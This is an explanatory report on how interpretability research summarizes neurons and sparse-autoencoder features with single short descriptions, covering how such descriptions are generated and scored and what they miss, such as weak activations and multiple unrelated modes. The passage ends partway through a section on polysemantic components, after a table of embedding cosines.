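# What is lost when a model component is summarized by a single description

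## What is a single description of a model component, and how is it made?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks by studying their internal computations. A large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, has too many internal parts for people to study one at a time, so researchers often summarize each part in a few words, such as "days of the week" or "text in Arabic script". They usually have another language model write the summary. People use these summaries to search a model for a concept, label diagrams of its computations, monitor it and change its output. A summary this short leaves out some of the part's behaviour, and how much it leaves out depends on the part and on how the summary was made.

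### Neurons, attention heads and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a long list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Most current language models are transformers, in which every layer has an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The attention module consists of several attention heads, which mainly carry information from one token position to another, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Induction heads, a well-studied example, match a pattern from earlier in the text and copy its continuation, so that after one mention of "Ada Lovelace" the model predicts "Lovelace" the next time "Ada" appears.

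Each neuron in the MLP computes one number for each token, called its activation, and researchers say the neuron "fires" when that number is above zero. In the ideal case, a neuron has one simple role that a single word describes well. Barez and colleagues imagine a neuron whose activation is large on the word "blue" and close to zero everywhere else. Changing that activation would move the output towards or away from blue things.

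Many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of text, and researchers call them polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2023) studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. One of them responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Each combination amounts to a direction in the space of possible activations. The directions overlap a little, but this causes few errors as long as only a few concepts are present at once. In the same small model, one neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages. A passage is rarely in two languages, so the model loses little by having them share a neuron. Arabic script is only a small part of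 what that neuron responds to, and no single neuron represents it. The direction for Arabic script has sizeable weights on 27 neurons.

Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without it, as a toy case from Bricken and colleagues shows. Suppose four concepts, A to D, never occur together and are equally common, each predicts a different next token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, and its average prediction error (cross-entropy loss) is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the error is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training favours the neuron that fires for two concepts because it gives the lower error.

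A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for recovering the separate directions. It is a small second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the large one as a sum of a few entries from a big dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

Here x is the list of activations on one token, b is a constant offset, each d is a direction, and each f(x) is a nonnegative number giving the strength of that direction on that token. Each dictionary entry is a feature, and f(x) is the feature's activation. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and its reconstruction, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of all the f(x). The penalty pushes most feature activations to zero on each token.

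Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation samples from their small model and focused on one with 4,096 features. One feature fires on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. One of the researchers also rated neurons and features for interpretability on a 14-point scale, without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not even guess its role, while the median feature scored 12. This is good evidence that short descriptions suit features much better than they suit neurons, although the model was tiny.

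In this report, a component is any part of a model that can have its own description, such as a neuron, a feature or an attention head.

### From recorded activations to a sentence

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced the standard method in May 2023 in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, where they used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version for SAE features that follows the same basic steps.

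Researchers first run a corpus, a large collection of text, through the model and record how strongly each component fires on each token. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens, cut into passages of 256. Even with a corpus of that size, about 30% of the features in one dictionary of about 131,000 for Google's Gemma 2 9B fired fewer than 200 times, and 15% never fired. With text closer to the model's training data, the shares fell to 15% and 1%. A description can only reflect what the component did on the corpus the researchers chose.

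The next step is to choose examples. According to Atkinson and Feucht's (2024) course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, Bills and colleagues ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and kept the 20 that activated a neuron most strongly. They had found that such examples led to better explanations than random ones. Other teams also include examples with weaker activations. Bricken and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 49 examples per feature: ten from the top of the activation range, two from each of twelve lower bands, five random passages, and ten in which the tokens that most strongly activated the feature appeared in other contexts. Paulo and colleagues used 40 examples of 32 tokens each and compared several ways of sampling them.

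A language model, the explainer, then reads the examples and writes the description. In the prompt used by Paulo and colleagues, markers surround the tokens on which the feature fires, and a number after each example shows how strongly it fires. The prompt includes a demonstration in which the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment."

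The instructions around that demonstration call for a short interpretation, let the explainer pass over uninformative examples, and include the line "Do not make lists of possible interpretations." These instructions make sense if the aim is a readable label for each of a million features, which the pipeline can produce for about $200. But an explainer that finds two unrelated patterns in the examples must either drop one or use a phrase vague enough to cover both.

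### Scoring a description

A description can be too broad or too narrow. In July 2024, EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, gave the example of a feature that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word *stop*" covers every case where the feature fires, but it is too broad because it also covers many where the feature doesn't fire. The description "*stop* after *don't*" is too narrow because the feature also fires after "won't".

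Bricken and colleagues define specificity as how often the described concept is present when the component fires, and sensitivity as how often the component fires when the concept is present. The broad description of the "stop" feature has high specificity and low sensitivity, and the narrow one has the reverse. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) call sensitivity "precision" and specificity "recall", because they treat the description as the thing being tested.

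All three common scores are based on the idea that a second model given only a good description should be able to predict when the component fires.

In simulation scoring, the method of Bills and colleagues, the second model reads the description and a passage and predicts an activation for every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. Most components are inactive on most text, so a few random passages would hardly test a description, and scorers usually mix in top-activating passages. Huang and colleagues report that the published GPT-2 scores came from ten passages per neuron, five random and five top-activating. Bills and colleagues also tried a more demanding test, in which they replaced the real activations in GPT-2 XL with the simulated ones and measured how much its output changed. That took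 a lot of compute, and they mostly relied on the correlation.

Detection scoring requires less of the second model, which only has to predict whether the component fires anywhere in a passage. It is given the description and a few whole passages, and outputs 1 or 0 for each. Paulo and colleagues tested each feature on 100 passages where it fires, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 where it does not. If the description is about positions in American football, the model should output 1 for a passage on the tight end Rob Gronkowski and 0 for one on the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*.

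Fuzzing scoring works at the level of tokens. Every passage has some tokens between markers, and the second model judges whether the markers are in the right place. EleutherAI took seven activating passages from each tenth of the range, marked the correct tokens in five of them and marked randomly chosen inactive tokens in the other two. With the football description, markers around "running backs" are right, while those around "about" and "men" are wrong.

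The same description can score very differently on detection and fuzzing. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, the description "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The second model could recognize a marked "is" as a linking verb, but so many sentences contain linking verbs that the description did not help it predict which passages make the feature fire. Across their test features, the median description scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, compared with 0.51 for randomly assigned descriptions. A typical description therefore gives real information about a feature but still leads to many wrong predictions.

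The two newer scores are popular partly because they are cheaper. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features, with Meta's Llama 70B as the second model and 100 passages per feature, costs $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing, and at least $3,600 for simulation. A high score on any of the three can still mislead, partly because scores depend heavily on which passages are used in the test.

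### The first large-scale attempt

Bills and colleagues produced explanations for all 307,200 neurons in their model. OpenAI, where they worked, said in its announcement that the vast majority of the explanations score poorly. Over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues, using the released data, counted about 1,700, or roughly 0.6% of the total. A score of 0.8 meant only that, in GPT-4's simulation, the explanation accounted for most of the neuron's *top-activating* behaviour. OpenAI also said most of these well-explained neurons were not very interesting.

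One reason for the low scores was that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. Another seems to have been the choice of neurons as the unit. Atkinson and Feucht report that neurons in layer 10 scored 0.147 on average. When Bills and colleagues searched the same layer for directions that a short explanation would fit, the average rose to 0.718. The search selected for easy cases, so the higher average is not representative of the layer as a whole. But it does show that the layer contained patterns that a sentence could capture and that single neurons did not match those patterns, which is the problem SAEs are meant to solve.

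OpenAI also acknowledged limits to the explanations. Some neurons may behave in ways that are "impossible to describe succinctly", either because they represent many concepts or because they represent one that people have no word for. The explanations also cover only the text that makes a neuron fire, not what the neuron does as a result. A neuron that fires on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and the same explanation would fit both. The explanations also describe a correlation in one body of text, so even a high-scoring one could do very badly on a different kind of text.

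### Labels, sentences and vectors in use

Summaries of components come in three forms. The most visible is the label in a feature browser, a website where people look up components and see the texts that activate them. For instance, Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* page lists labels made with an adapted version of OpenAI's method, such as "terms and contexts related to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) or businesses".

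Steering means raising or lowering a component's activation by hand to change what the model writes. Bricken and colleagues held their Arabic-script feature at its highest observed value while the model continued the sequence "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10". Across the features they steered, the generated text matched the interpretation. They also propose monitoring, in which a developer watches a particular feature while the model runs. In both cases people choose the feature by its label, so they won't expect any behavior that the label leaves out.

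Full sentences and longer phrases are common in work on circuits. A circuit is a diagram of the components that together produce some behaviour, with arrows showing how information flows between them, and it is hard to read unless each component has a caption. Captions can describe individual neurons as well as SAE features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives neurons short descriptions, one of which begins 'the word "that" in definitions'. The captioning system in *ADAG* (2026) writes one description of the text that activates a component and another of the continuations it promotes. The prompt for the second description specifies "as few words as possible". *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) tests such captions by giving a model the evidence about one feature and ten candidate descriptions, then checking whether it picks the right one.

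The third form is an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Bills and colleagues embedded each of their neuron explanations, grouped the results into clusters and had GPT-4 name each cluster (quoted in Willison, 2023). People can then browse hundreds of thousands of neurons by theme. Paulo and colleagues also use embeddings to score descriptions, by measuring how close a description lies to passages that activate the feature and to passages that do not. This costs about $50 per 100,000 features. An embedding of a description lacks any information the description left out. It also gives a component a single location, even if the component has two unrelated meanings that belong in different places.

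### Practice in 2026

The models that write the descriptions have changed since 2023, but the format has mostly stayed the same. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) describes a typical pipeline, which samples documents from across a feature's activation range, asks a language model for a description of 10 to 20 tokens, and checks the description by simulation.

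Much current work still relies on the strongest examples alone. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash receives 32-token windows around a feature's highest activations and condenses them into one description. *ScopeSAE* (2026) sends top-activating contexts to GPT-4o, which returns a description and a score. GPT-4o also classifies the feature by its "dominant trigger type", which presupposes that one type of trigger dominates.

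According to *SAEExplainer* (2026), the main difficulty is now describing features faithfully rather than finding them, and existing methods tend to over-generalize. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) repeats the advice to treat automated descriptions only as hypotheses. Some newer systems depart from the standard pipeline. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) translates a feature's direction directly into words without looking at examples, and *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) sorts a neuron's activating texts into groups before describing it. The field's default is still one short description per component.

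Four kinds of information can get lost on the way to that description:

- **Weak activations:** the texts on which the component fires only faintly, which an explainer never reads if it receives only top-activating examples.
- **Further modes:** second and third groups of inputs, unrelated to the first, that also make the component fire.
- **Changed contexts:** what the component does on other kinds of text, or when the same content appears in different words.
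- **Effects on the output:** what the component makes the model more or less likely to write, which a description of its inputs does not cover.

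## What does a component do when it is only weakly active?

Weak activations can make up most of a component's firings. How much a description loses by leaving them out depends on how that loss is measured.

Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 tokens out of a million. On 50 of them it fires at strength 10, and the text is about a bridge. On the other 950 it fires at strength 1, and the text has nothing to do with bridges. An explainer that reads the 20 or 40 strongest examples will label the feature "bridge". The share of the feature's behaviour that this label covers could be almost anything:

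| What one counts | Calculation | Share covered by "bridge" |
|---|---|---|
| Firings | 50 out of 1,000 | 5% |
| Total activation | 500 out of 1,450 | 34% |
| Squared activation | 5,000 out of 5,950 | 84% |

Someone predicting the feature's activations from the label would guess 10 on the 50 bridge tokens and 0 everywhere else. Those guesses correlate at 0.92 with the true activations, although they miss 95% of the firings. Correlation works with squared quantities, so one firing at strength 10 counts as much as a hundred at strength 1. For a feature this rare, the correlation is close to the square root of the bridge tokens' share of the total squared activation. That share is 0.84, and its square root is 0.92.

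The right measure depends on what the description is for. The count of firings matters to someone who uses the feature to tell whether a text is about a bridge, because they will be wrong 19 times out of 20 when it fires. Total activation is a better measure of the feature's influence if its effect on the output is proportional to its activation. Squared activation is closest to the training objective of an SAE, which penalizes squared errors. Even with all three measures, we would not know whether the model uses the weak firings.

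### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The invented feature simplifies a famous real one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The largest SAE had about 34 million features, and one of them fires most strongly on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its highest observed value, the model started to identify itself as the bridge.

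To measure the specificity of a feature for Arabic script, a program only has to check which characters are in the text. No such program exists for "about the Golden Gate Bridge". The researchers therefore had another model, Claude 3 Opus, compare about 1,000 firings of the feature with its description and grade each one from 0 to 3:

- **0:** the description is irrelevant to the whole passage.
- **1:** the description is only vaguely related to the passage, or relates to a part of it away from the marked text.
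- **2:** the description is loosely related to the marked text, or relates to the words around it.
- **3:** the description cleanly identifies the marked text.

The strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge. Weaker ones were also on other tourist attractions, similar bridges and monuments, and the grades fell as the activation fell. Templeton and colleagues saw the same decline in three other features, for brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. The transit feature fires strongly on trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes. It fires weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for a particular part. A through-hole is a little like a tunnel, but a reader would be unlikely to predict these firings from the label. The researchers chose these four features because they were easy to interpret, so the decline may well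 be worse in a typical feature.

The Arabic-script feature of Bricken and colleagues follows the same pattern, with exact counts. Arabic script's share is 81% overall, but it rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5.

Robert_AIZI, who had worked on sparse autoencoders with another team, objected to the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" in *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). The post argued that the bridge is irrelevant to most of the tokens where the feature fires, by Anthropic's own grading. Robert_AIZI thought the label fitted less than 10% of the firings, and compared it to calling water "the drowning liquid", which describes a real association in extreme cases but very little of what there is to know about water.

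The 10% figure was read by eye from a published graph. Robert_AIZI put the split between weak and strong firings at 90 to 10 or more, and possibly 99 to 1. If the strong firings were ten times as strong as the weak ones, as in the invented feature, the label would cover 53% of the total activation at 90 to 10 but only 9% at 99 to 1. So the graph supports the claim that the label misdescribes most firings, but it doesn't show how much of the feature's total activation falls outside the label.

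Templeton and colleagues' account of the weak firings also sounds more favourable than Robert_AIZI's. They mention San Francisco landmarks and other monuments, while Robert_AIZI sees irrelevant text. Both can be right, since the related landmarks may be in the middle of the activation range and the irrelevant texts at the bottom, where most of the firings are.

The way researchers display examples makes it easy to miss how often a feature fires at each activation level. Anthropic's feature browser shows examples from evenly spaced intervals of activation, so an interval with a handful of firings gets as much room as one with nearly all of them. Robert_AIZI suggested printing the share of firings next to each interval, which would take almost no effort and let a reader see whether the label describes 5% of the feature's firings or 95%.

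### Why a feature fires weakly on unrelated text

Some weak firings may simply be leakage from other directions. An SAE computes a feature's activation in three steps. It multiplies the model's activations by a list of weights belonging to that feature and adds up the results, then adds a constant offset, then replaces any negative number with zero:

f(x) = max(0, w·x + b)

The weights w detect one direction. Suppose the detector for "bridge" has an overlap of 0.1 with the direction for tax law. A passage that contains 10 units of the tax-law direction then gives the bridge feature an activation of 10 × 0.1 = 1, even though the passage doesn't mention a bridge. An offset of −1 would remove this activation, but it would also reduce every activation caused by a real mention of a bridge by 1. With thousands of overlapping directions, there are probably many such small activations.

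*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) gives one reason to ignore the weakest activations. Larger activations go with a closer match between the input and the feature's detector, so a small activation probably means that the input lacks the signal the feature detects. The paper recommends a minimum threshold for evaluating features. Templeton and colleagues also expect very weak activations to mean little. They found that setting activations below a threshold to zero can improve specificity without making the SAE's reconstruction much worse. The invented feature shows how reconstruction can suffer so little, since removing its weak firings would delete 95% of the firings but only 16% of the squared activation.

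Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the outputs of attention layers and closely studied one feature from a small two-layer model. The feature fires when "board" is likely to come next because the current word was followed by "board" earlier in the text. For example, it fires on "black" if "blackboard" has already appeared. The researchers wrote a short program to detect this pattern and compared its output with the feature's activations. The two mostly agreed when the feature was moderately or strongly active, but when it was weakly active, it often fired where the program found no such pattern. The paper lists possible causes of this mismatch.

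Kissane and colleagues think these mismatches have "mundane reasons". The simplest is that the program was too crude. Among the mismatches in the middle of the range, they found looser versions of the pattern that the program had missed. Similarly, Bricken and colleagues' check for DNA sequences missed those with spaces, punctuation or missing letters, on which their DNA feature rightly fired. In such cases the description is better than its specificity score suggests.

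A second possible cause is that the dictionary is too small. The SAE for the "board" model had roughly 16,000 features, while the model's vocabulary alone has about 50,000 tokens. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features of the type "this particular token comes next because it did so before", so the model could easily need more features than the SAE has. A concept without its own feature may appear as weak activity across many other features. This is the worrying case for anyone who relies on descriptions of features, because none of them would mention the concept even though it is present in the activations.

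Their remaining explanation is superposition, in which the model stores concepts in overlapping directions. If this is right, some interference at low strength is unavoidable, however large the dictionary is. The interference would also affect the model's computations, since later layers receive the same overlapping signals.

Templeton and colleagues add two possibilities that would make weak firings meaningful. A feature's strength could reflect how confident the model is that a concept is present. Or a feature could fire strongly on central examples and weakly on related ones, so the Golden Gate feature might normally respond faintly to another San Francisco landmark. The description "Golden Gate Bridge" would then be too narrow, although the loss might be small because other features in the same dictionary have labels that refer to landmarks. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge",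 for example, the features that fire most strongly also include one for the word "bridge" in several languages and one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square.

Some evidence suggests that weak firings are partly an accident of training. Bricken and colleagues trained a second copy of their small model, identical except for its random starting point, and looked for the closest match to the Arabic-script feature. The two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91, but the new feature was more specific to Arabic script at strengths between 0 and 1. If the first feature's off-topic firings were essential to how such a model works, the second feature should have them too. But this is a single pair of features in a very small model, and the off-topic content may have moved elsewhere in the second copy.

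### Do strong activations matter most?

Templeton and colleagues were not very concerned about the low specificity of weak activations, because they hold that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. If that is right, a description of a component's largest activations covers the ones that matter most.

Bricken and colleagues had made the same argument eight months earlier. In their one-layer model, a feature acts almost directly on the scores for the next token, so doubling its activation roughly doubles its effect. In a model with many layers, later layers can amplify a signal, cancel it or leave it unused, and Bricken and colleagues write that the argument is no longer "watertight". They also plotted the Arabic-script feature's activations weighted by strength, the "total activation" measure in the invented example, and found that most of the total came from text in Arabic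 script.

The "board" feature gives more direct support. Kissane and colleagues switched it off wherever it fired in a sample of 10 million tokens and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Cases where "board" was the correct next token accounted for 82% of the total increase in error. So the description captures most of what this feature contributes to prediction, even though many of its weak firings remain unexplained. The other 18% came from cases where the correct next token was something else, and the description doesn't indicate which cases those are.

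An experiment by Templeton and colleagues complicates their claim. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet the unfinished sentence "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". The answer is Sacramento. They set each active feature to zero in turn and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. These are the intermediate steps one would hope to find. But the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt, and the California feature was the 97th. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects.

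A feature's effect in a given context is roughly its activation multiplied by the output's responsiveness to that feature's direction. Templeton and colleagues computed this product for each feature and found that it correlated at 0.8 with the effect of switching the feature off. A feature with an activation of 1 therefore has as much effect as one with an activation of 10 if the output is ten times as responsive to the weaker feature.

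However, the Kobe Bryant result doesn't refute the claim about strong activations. It compares different features on one prompt, while the claim that matters for descriptions compares strong and weak firings of the same feature. A feature that ranks 70th on a prompt could still be near the top of its own range. Templeton and colleagues also describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked. Still, the result means that researchers need to measure a feature's effects rather than infer them from its activations.

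Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, made the comparison within single neurons. They worked with ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs, and tested it on the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded the change for every image. The neuron's impact on an image x was

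I(x) = ½ (change in accuracy − change in loss)

where loss is the network's prediction error, each change is the value with the neuron minus the value without it, and each is a fraction of the network's total over all images. A positive impact means that the neuron helped. Oikarinen and Weng then ranked the images by how strongly they activated the neuron and added up the sizes of the impacts, ignoring their signs, from the top of the ranking downwards. If all images mattered equally, the top 10% would account for 10% of the total. These are the averages they found:

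| Images included, strongest first | First layer | Last group of layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

The claim about strong activations is correct for individual images. An image in the top 0.2% has about 7.6 times the impact of an average one, and about ten times in the last group of layers. But there are so few of these images that together they account for only 1.5% of the neuron's total impact. MILAN, an older description method, looks at the 15 strongest images for each neuron, which account for about 0.25%.

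Neurons can respond to quite different things in the rest of their range. One neuron in the last group of layers responds strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dogs. Methods that describe only the top of the range label it a snow neuron and miss the dogs. Another neuron responds to different kinds of birds at different strengths, so a description based on the images that activate it most strongly would have the right general subject but be too narrow.

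As a remedy, Oikarinen and Weng describe each neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, with weights fitted to the whole activation range. The snow neuron's description begins with 2.78 × snowmobile, 2.60 × ski and 1.97 × sled. To predict the neuron's activation on a new image, the method multiplies each weight by the estimated probability that the concept is present and adds the results. It picks concepts one at a time, up to ten, and stops when another would add too little. For ResNet-50, the predictions had a correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method.

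Oikarinen and Weng also ran a version of Bills and colleagues' harder test, which replaces a neuron's real activations with predicted ones. A perfect description scores 1, and always guessing the neuron's average scores 0. The best earlier method scored 0.02. The weighted sums scored 0.07, so even descriptions designed to cover the whole range of activations recovered very little of what these neurons do.

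It is hard to say how far the result applies to SAE features in language models. An SAE feature is exactly zero on nearly all tokens, and switching it off there changes nothing, so the top 0.2% of *all* tokens might include every firing and account for the feature's whole effect. The relevant comparison would be between strong and weak firings, but Oikarinen and Weng did not study SAEs. Their measure also ignores whether the neuron helped or hurt, so small random disturbances on thousands of images add to the total. Still, the experiment shows that strong activations can have larger individual effects without accounting for most of the total effect, which also depends on how many weak activations there are.

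### Forbidding weak activations

If weak activations are only noise, an SAE built without them should lose little. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) tried a drastic version of this, making every feature either fully on or fully off.

One motivating example is a feature in SmolLM2-135M, a small open language model. In the top 70% of its activation range, the feature fires inside docstrings, which are explanatory notes in Python code. In the bottom 30%, it fires on a much wider variety of text that isn't code. The explainer had examples from the whole range, but its description lists uses for special characters and symbols, such as marking comments and separating parameters. The description doesn't mention docstrings and gives little idea of the other texts. Adding weak examples to the explainer's prompt didn't produce a description that fit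 either part of the range well.

Quirke and colleagues mostly used transcoders. Like an SAE, a transcoder has a large dictionary of features, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, while an SAE reconstructs its own input. For each token, their version keeps the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero, with k between 16 and 128. The binary version then replaces every remaining positive activation with 1. The researchers trained both versions on 10 billion tokens, with three random starting points for each setting.

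They then had a language model describe 100 features from each of four layers and scored the descriptions by detection and fuzzing. On a plain average over features, the binary version scored at least as well as the ordinary one in every layer and for every k. One would expect this if weak activations were what descriptions failed to capture.

The advantage mostly disappeared when Quirke and colleagues weighted each feature by how often it fires. Some features in the binary transcoder fire extremely often, including one that fires on more than half of all tokens and in which the researchers could find no meaning. In the ordinary transcoder used for comparison, no feature fires on more than 10% of tokens. A few such frequent features hardly affect a plain average. For example, if nine features score 0.9 and each fire on 0.1% of tokens, and a tenth scores 0.5 and fires on 50%, the plain average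 is 0.86. Weighted by firings, the average is 0.51, because the tenth feature accounts for nearly all the firings.

Quirke and colleagues suspect, but cannot prove, that the binary transcoder moves information from weak activations into these very frequent features. They removed one source of polysemanticity and it seemed to reappear elsewhere, so they think it may be impossible to eliminate. They also found that the binary version did more damage to the language model's predictions when it replaced the original MLP, and they don't recommend it for most purposes.

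In one layer, features with poor descriptions mattered about as much per firing as features with fairly good ones. The researchers sorted the layer's binary features by fuzzing score, divided them into groups with about the same number of firings, and switched off one group at a time. Almost all groups had nearly the same effect on the model's predictions. Only two groups, both with very high scores, had larger effects.

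The extra prediction error from forcing every activation to 0 or 1 is not safe evidence about weak activations. Forcing them also erases the difference between a fairly strong activation and a very strong one, and the error could come from that loss. Templeton and colleagues took the milder step of rounding only the weakest activations to zero, and this did little harm to reconstruction, which suggests that some weak firings are dispensable.

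The result may also depend on model size. In a single run on the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, the binary version still scored higher after weighting, with 0.80 against 0.66 on fuzzing and 0.70 against 0.67 on detection. If this advantage persisted in more runs and larger models, the case that this content always reappears elsewhere would be much weaker.

### Describing ranges of activation

Another approach keeps the weak activations and describes them separately. In the invented example, one could label activations around 10 "bridge" and give activations around 1 a different label, or mark them "unknown".

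Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, developed a method of this type called NeuronLens. They use "neuron" for any single number in the list that a model passes from layer to layer. They treated each class in a labelled dataset as a concept. In AG-News, for example, the classes are world, sports, business, and science and technology news. They found that a neuron's activations on all the training texts of one class roughly follow a bell curve. In the neurons most active for a concept, the curves for different classes often have different centres and overlap only a little. In less active neurons and in early layers, they overlap much more.

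NeuronLens gives each concept the range

[μ − τσ, μ + τσ]

where μ is the neuron's average activation on texts of that class, σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread, and τ sets the width. Haider and colleagues use τ = 2.5, which covers nearly 99% of a bell curve. A neuron with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.4 on business news would have the range from 3 to 5 for "business".

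They tested these ranges by trying to make a model fail on one class while leaving the others intact. The usual method sets the most relevant neurons to zero on every text. NeuronLens sets a neuron to zero only when its activation falls inside the range for the target class. The table gives the resulting drops in accuracy, in percentage points, for GPT-2 and for Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta:

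| Model and dataset | Target class, whole neurons | Target class, ranges only | Other classes, whole neurons | Other classes, ranges only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG-News | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, Emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia-14 | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, AG-News | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, Emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama, DBPedia-14 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

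The ranges are almost as good at removing the target class, and they do less damage to the other classes. The largest improvement, about 25 points, is for Llama on DBPedia-14, a dataset of encyclopedia entries in 14 classes. Even there, the other classes still lose 66 points, so the intervention is far from precise. For GPT-2 on the same dataset, the loss is only 1.5 points.

The width of the ranges probably explains part of the remaining damage. If two classes have the same standard deviation, their ranges overlap unless their averages are more than five standard deviations apart. NeuronLens can't separate the two classes within the overlap. A smaller τ would reduce the overlap but would also miss more texts from the target class.

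Using ranges also did less damage to the model's general abilities. Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly it predicts that text, was 7.0 before any intervention. It rose to 12.2 when the researchers switched off whole neurons for DBPedia-14 classes, and to 7.9 when they used ranges. Haider and colleagues also applied ranges to SAE features, which did less damage to other classes than switching off whole features. Activation strength therefore seems to carry information about content in SAE features as well, at least for the classes they tested.

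This is good evidence that one label for a whole neuron loses usable information, but weaker evidence that ranges would give people a full description, because the concepts come from the datasets. NeuronLens can find the range for "business" only because someone has already sorted the texts into business and other news. It can't reveal that a neuron also responds to Korean or to legal citations if no class in the dataset covers them. A range also doesn't separate two unrelated groups of texts that both activate a component strongly.

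A method can describe each part of the range without fixed classes, but the descriptions get long. An earlier method by La Rosa and colleagues divides a neuron's range into five parts and explains each one separately, which produces 15 concepts per neuron. Oikarinen and Weng consider this hard to understand. The texts in a part of the range also need something in common before anyone can name it. For the neuron that responds to snow at high strength and dogs at low strength, two short labels would be a clear improvement on one. But the docstring feature fires weakly on so many kinds of text that any specific label for its lower range may be inaccurate.

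## Does one component respond to several unrelated things?

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and so do some SAE features, although different ways of counting these modes give different answers. A single summary describes such a component poorly, and the errors differ between sentence and embedding summaries.

### One summary for several modes

One neuron in Bricken and colleagues' small model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. If these four kinds of text were equally common, the description "academic citations" would have a specificity of 25%, because three out of four firings would be on something else. A phrase that covers all four, such as "text in a recognizable style or format", would have a specificity of 100% but a sensitivity close to zero, because a huge amount of text fits the phrase without making the neuron fire. In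 *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) quote "variety of words on variety of topics" as an example of what language models write when they see only the activations. A list of the four kinds of text would avoid both problems, but Paulo and colleagues' prompt forbids it.

With an embedding, we can calculate the loss. Suppose that each mode has its own direction in the embedding space and that these directions are orthogonal, meaning that the cosine similarity between any two of them is 0. A system then represents the component by the average embedding of its example texts. If mode i supplies a share wᵢ of the examples, the cosine between the average and that mode is

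wᵢ / √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₖ²)

With k equally common modes, this comes to 1/√k.

| Shares of the modes | Cosine with the largest mode | Cosine with the smallest mode |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal modes | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Five equal modes | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| 95% and 5% | 0.999 | 0.05 |

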